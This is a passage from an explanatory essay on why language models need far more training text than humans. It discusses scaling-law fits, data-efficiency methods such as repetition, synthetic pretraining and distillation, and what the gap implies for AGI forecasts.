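With the 2022 exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, a compute-optimal model needs 8.5 times as many tokens as an infinitely large model that performs equally well. Patel's figure is about ten. If the compute-optimal model needed 15 trillion tokens, the infinitely large one would still need almost 2 trillion, about 9,000 times as many as a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The exponents from 2022 were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. The new exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, lower the factor to 7.1. With them, a model 20 times as large would need only about a quarter as much text.

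But leading models are not compute-optimal. Developers make them smaller and train them on more text because small models are cheaper to run. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), these models are up to 100 times past the compute-optimal point. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the size penalty is several times larger than the data penalty, and the same reasoning gives a possible saving of 160 to 200 times. This weakens Patel's argument about size, but if the gap is fifty thousand, a factor of at least 250 would remain unexplained.

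### How far can one trust the formula?

These calculations apply the formula far beyond the evidence that supports it. A brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of experience has one token for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with less than about 0.4 tokens per parameter because those models did much worse than the formula predicts.

Ordinary training can make a larger model worse than a smaller one. When Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens with no limit on computation, one with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The formula can't describe this, because in it more parameters always lower the loss. With a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, the larger network had the lower loss. The exponent for size was then about 1 instead of 0.34, so changing the training method had changed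 how quickly loss falls as networks grow.

The formula also assumes that extra parameters help equally however much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this causes the largest errors when size and data are most out of balance, as they are in the brain. They put the two penalties in brackets and raise their sum to a power, which lets size and data interact. The factor for unlimited parameters has the same form in their version, but the exponents differ:

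| Training runs | Formula | a | b | Largest saving from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| The same, refitted | original | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Farseer, a collection of 404 runs | original | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Farseer | with interaction | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues' own | original | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 |
| Videau and colleagues' own | with interaction | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 |

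The interaction was weak in the 2022 data, so it matters more for some collections of models than for others. None of the fits gives a saving of more than a factor of about 14 from a compute-optimal start, but all of them come from networks with far more text per parameter than a brain has.

A more basic problem with placing people on this curve is that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022, although people were better at most other language tasks. So nobody knows what loss a network would need to match a person, or whether any loss would be low enough.

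Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Enlarging today's networks without changing how they learn would probably not close the gap, and to that extent the evidence supports him. But it doesn't show why the human curve is different.

### Making a fixed amount of text go further

Developers had little reason to make networks learn more from the same amount of data while they could download more text. That is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%.

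The easiest way to reduce the need for new text is to repeat existing text. Training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well on average as training on fresh text, but the limit depends on the subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the share of high-quality text fixed and replaced more and more of it with repeats. Results for mathematics held up fairly well, but those for Wikipedia text got much worse beyond two repeats. Perhaps this is because a model can keep learning a method from the same problems, while repeating one encyclopedia article doesn't supply the facts in another.

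A better training recipe helps more. The stronger penalty on large parameter values alone provided a factor of 2.29 of the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated. The best combination they actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. They also found that distilling eight networks into one, the same size as each of the eight, preserved 83% of the improvement. Other researchers have since combined such methods on 100 million tokens and reported a saving of about 12.9-fold.

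Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving for an already pretrained model. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6% on three tests. One copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it came from using smaller batches, which might also have helped the copy trained on 73 billion tokens.

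Another way is to have a model write new text based on the old. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, starts by finding pairs of related documents in a collection. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then writes many more documents the same way for pretraining. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses much of what two documents on the same idea have in common. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. A stronger model helped to find the related pairs but did not write the new documents.

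Models can also begin training on data that contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on grids of cells that change step by step, with each cell's next value depending on its neighbours. Every grid followed a different random rule, so a model had to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one. After 164 million tokens of this data, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and predicted it up to 6% better. They also did better than models that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

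Starting with the grids looked like a way to give a network a useful prior with very little computation, but much of the gain depended on the network's starting values. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* repeated the experiment and found a 5.4% improvement with the original random starting values. Smaller starting values for the token embeddings helped both kinds of model, but they helped the models trained without the grids more, and the gap closed. When both kinds of model got the same total computation, starting with the grids never beat training only on text. When the grids were added to the usual training, they still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. It is therefore still possible that such a prior is useful to a learner with as little text as a child.

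These savings don't simply multiply. For example, Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.17 already includes the benefit of unlimited size, so it can't be multiplied by the 8.5 from the scaling law. Most of the methods also take extra computation, so they are worthwhile only for a developer who is short of text.

The low price of text explains why developers did not use these methods earlier, but it explains the gap itself less well. Robot developers have always had to pay for their data, yet their robots still need far more of it than a person learning to steer a robot arm. The BabyLM contest has rewarded language models that learn from few words since 2023, and its winners still cannot do much of what a child can. The entrants had small budgets, so a large company might do better. But if developers only had to try to use less data, we would expect clearer progress where people have tried.

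### Have the learners become more efficient?

Models have improved a lot since 2019, and some of that could be progress in sample efficiency. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better training text from that of better model design. For each of several years, they took a published training recipe and a published collection of text, and they trained small models on the combinations of recipe and text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were training a program to pick out the most useful pages from a far larger part of the web.

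Newer text reduced the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of computation. This implies that newer text reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 3.5, and better design reduced it by a factor of about 1.9, or almost half.

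Patel and Han caution that their comparison of small models may not hold for large ones. Much of the work on design went into making very large training runs possible, and a comparison of small models doesn't measure that benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which can learn from lower-quality pages too. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, which contributed much of the progress of the last two years.

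Published estimates of "algorithmic progress" are higher, but they don't measure sample efficiency either. They measure savings in computation, which a developer can achieve without needing any less text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Byrnes, lists three estimates, all close to a threefold or fourfold saving each year.

Progress in pretraining has also sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Until the beginning of 2026, the loss on a set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More computation, more text, better text or a better method could each have this effect. We can't tell whether the models learn more from each token without also knowing how many tokens they trained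 on. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds a curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, points out that this kind of loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure what that later training adds.

### Choosing, planning and remembering

The remaining explanation is that people learn differently, for example by choosing what to find out next. A child who doesn't understand a word can ask about it, whereas a model in pretraining gets the next page whether or not it has already learned what is on it. The pupil looking for an exam's pass mark needed about a thousand random examples but only ten that he chose himself. EMPA also lost most of its advantage when it explored at random.

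Choosing what to ask helps much more with finding a rule than with learning many separate facts. A good question can eliminate half of the possible rules, so 13 questions can be enough to find the right one among 5,000, but they aren't enough to learn what 5,000 unfamiliar words mean. Choice can therefore better explain how people quickly discover how a game works than how they learn a vocabulary. Developers have moved a little toward giving models this kind of choice. In reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, a model gets feedback on its own mistakes, though somebody else still picks the problems.

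People also plan, and so do the game-playing programs that need the least play to learn. Language models trained by reward usually have no separate world model to practise in. This matters less in mathematics and programming, where running a real check is easier and more accurate than imagining the result. It matters more for tasks such as managing a project, where the real result may take months. A model that reasons in writing before it acts also does some planning, using what it learned about the world in pretraining.

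People easily plan on several scales. Someone travelling to Rome thinks about the flight and the hotel, and leaves each footstep until later. Most programs with a world model predict one small action at a time, so errors build up well before the end of a long plan. Language can describe a plan at any scale, which may be one reason language models do well at long tasks.

Byrnes argues that comparisons between machines and people should count imagined practice as well as real practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and imagined the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would still want to count all 40 million, because a person's practice, real and imagined, has to fit into one life. One reply is that the brain may run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds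 this implausible.

People also keep what they learn, and each new skill becomes part of the prior for the next. A language model usually loses what it picked up in a session. Training changes a network permanently, but the network tends to forget what it is no longer trained on. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models that started with artificial data gradually lost the skills they had learned from it once they moved on to ordinary text. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented this. If networks have to keep seeing examples of everything they have learned, some of the data they need may serve only to prevent forgetting, though nobody has measured how much.

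The basic rule for changing connections seems a less promising explanation. A training program works out how every parameter affected the error, all at once, and the brain probably can't do exactly that. But researchers have designed many rules that a brain could follow, and on computers these generally work less well than the standard method. A newer method called Muon improves on the usual way of adjusting parameters, but the gain is small compared with a factor of thousands.

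Differences in choosing, planning and remembering are the most plausible explanation for the gap that remains after allowing for prior experience and size, but the direct evidence comes mostly from games. No one has built a network that uses all three to learn language from a child's experience, so something else may be missing.

### What people conclude about the future

Forecasts based on this gap differ widely. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can.

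Byrnes expects someone to discover a far better learning algorithm that is closer to what the brain does. He guesses that it could reach human level on about one consumer graphics chip, even when learning everything from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that something fundamental is missing, and concludes that AGI is not close because nobody knows how to supply it. As Byrnes has pointed out, the two views are compatible, because an algorithm could take a long time to find and still need little computing power to run.

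The essay Byrnes replied to, on the forum LessWrong, takes a third position. Its author argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that most of the rest can be closed with familiar methods such as world models, synthetic text, larger networks and better memory. Because these methods usually reduce the need for data by using more computation, the author thinks that training an AGI will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer chip can supply. Governments could then control AGI more easily by regulating large data centres.

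The brain shows that it is possible to learn from much less text, so it is reasonable to expect that better methods exist, though they could still need a lot of computation. Programs that learn an Atari game from two hours of play can take 17 to 75 hours of computation to do it, and Kim and colleagues saved text by training many networks instead of one. We can't estimate from the gap in data how much computation a better algorithm would need. Byrnes bases his low estimate on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and says that sample efficiency is not his main reason for it.

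Bouchard's conclusion depends on whether AGI needs to learn as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 used fewer actions than people in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although its training was very inefficient. If enough abilities carry over to new tasks, AGI could arrive while training is still inefficient. If too many jobs require years of accumulated learning, Bouchard may be right that an essential part is missing. Even then, not knowing how to solve a problem today is poor evidence of how long solving it will take.

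The LessWrong essay is right that known methods can save data and that many well-known comparisons are unfair, but it doesn't show that these methods account for the whole difference. In pretraining, the methods measured so far mostly reduce the data needed by a factor of two to twenty, and several of these savings overlap. The author also concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. On driving, he puts the chance at about 60% that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after around two years of varied driving experience. Two years is several hundred times as long as a teenager's 20 hours of lessons, and the network would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

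Patel argues that developers can earn a lot of money without closing the gap, because one training run serves billions of sessions. If a run costs a billion dollars and the model then handles a billion sessions, training adds only a dollar to the cost of each. This argument works for common tasks, such as fixing a programming error. It works less well for knowledge that only one customer needs, such as how one factory's machines tend to fail, or for knowledge that soon goes out of date. Partly for this reason, Patel expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than when he wrote. He also notes that AI companies plan to automate their own research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

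Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a better algorithm would be enough. He points out that programmers have left a huge public record of their work, but for most other work, such as negotiating with an armed group or raising money for a company, there are only descriptions and advice. A model trained on this commentary may learn to write well about a task without being able to do it, and even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't learn from records that don't exist. Reed therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on letting AI systems work in the real economy, where they can try things and see what happens.

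Efficiency can't replace missing experience, but it determines how much experience a learner needs. New employees can often do a job well after a few months of watching, asking questions and making mistakes, even though they usually start without a record of how earlier employees did it. A machine that learned as efficiently would still need access to the workplace, but a few months there might be enough.
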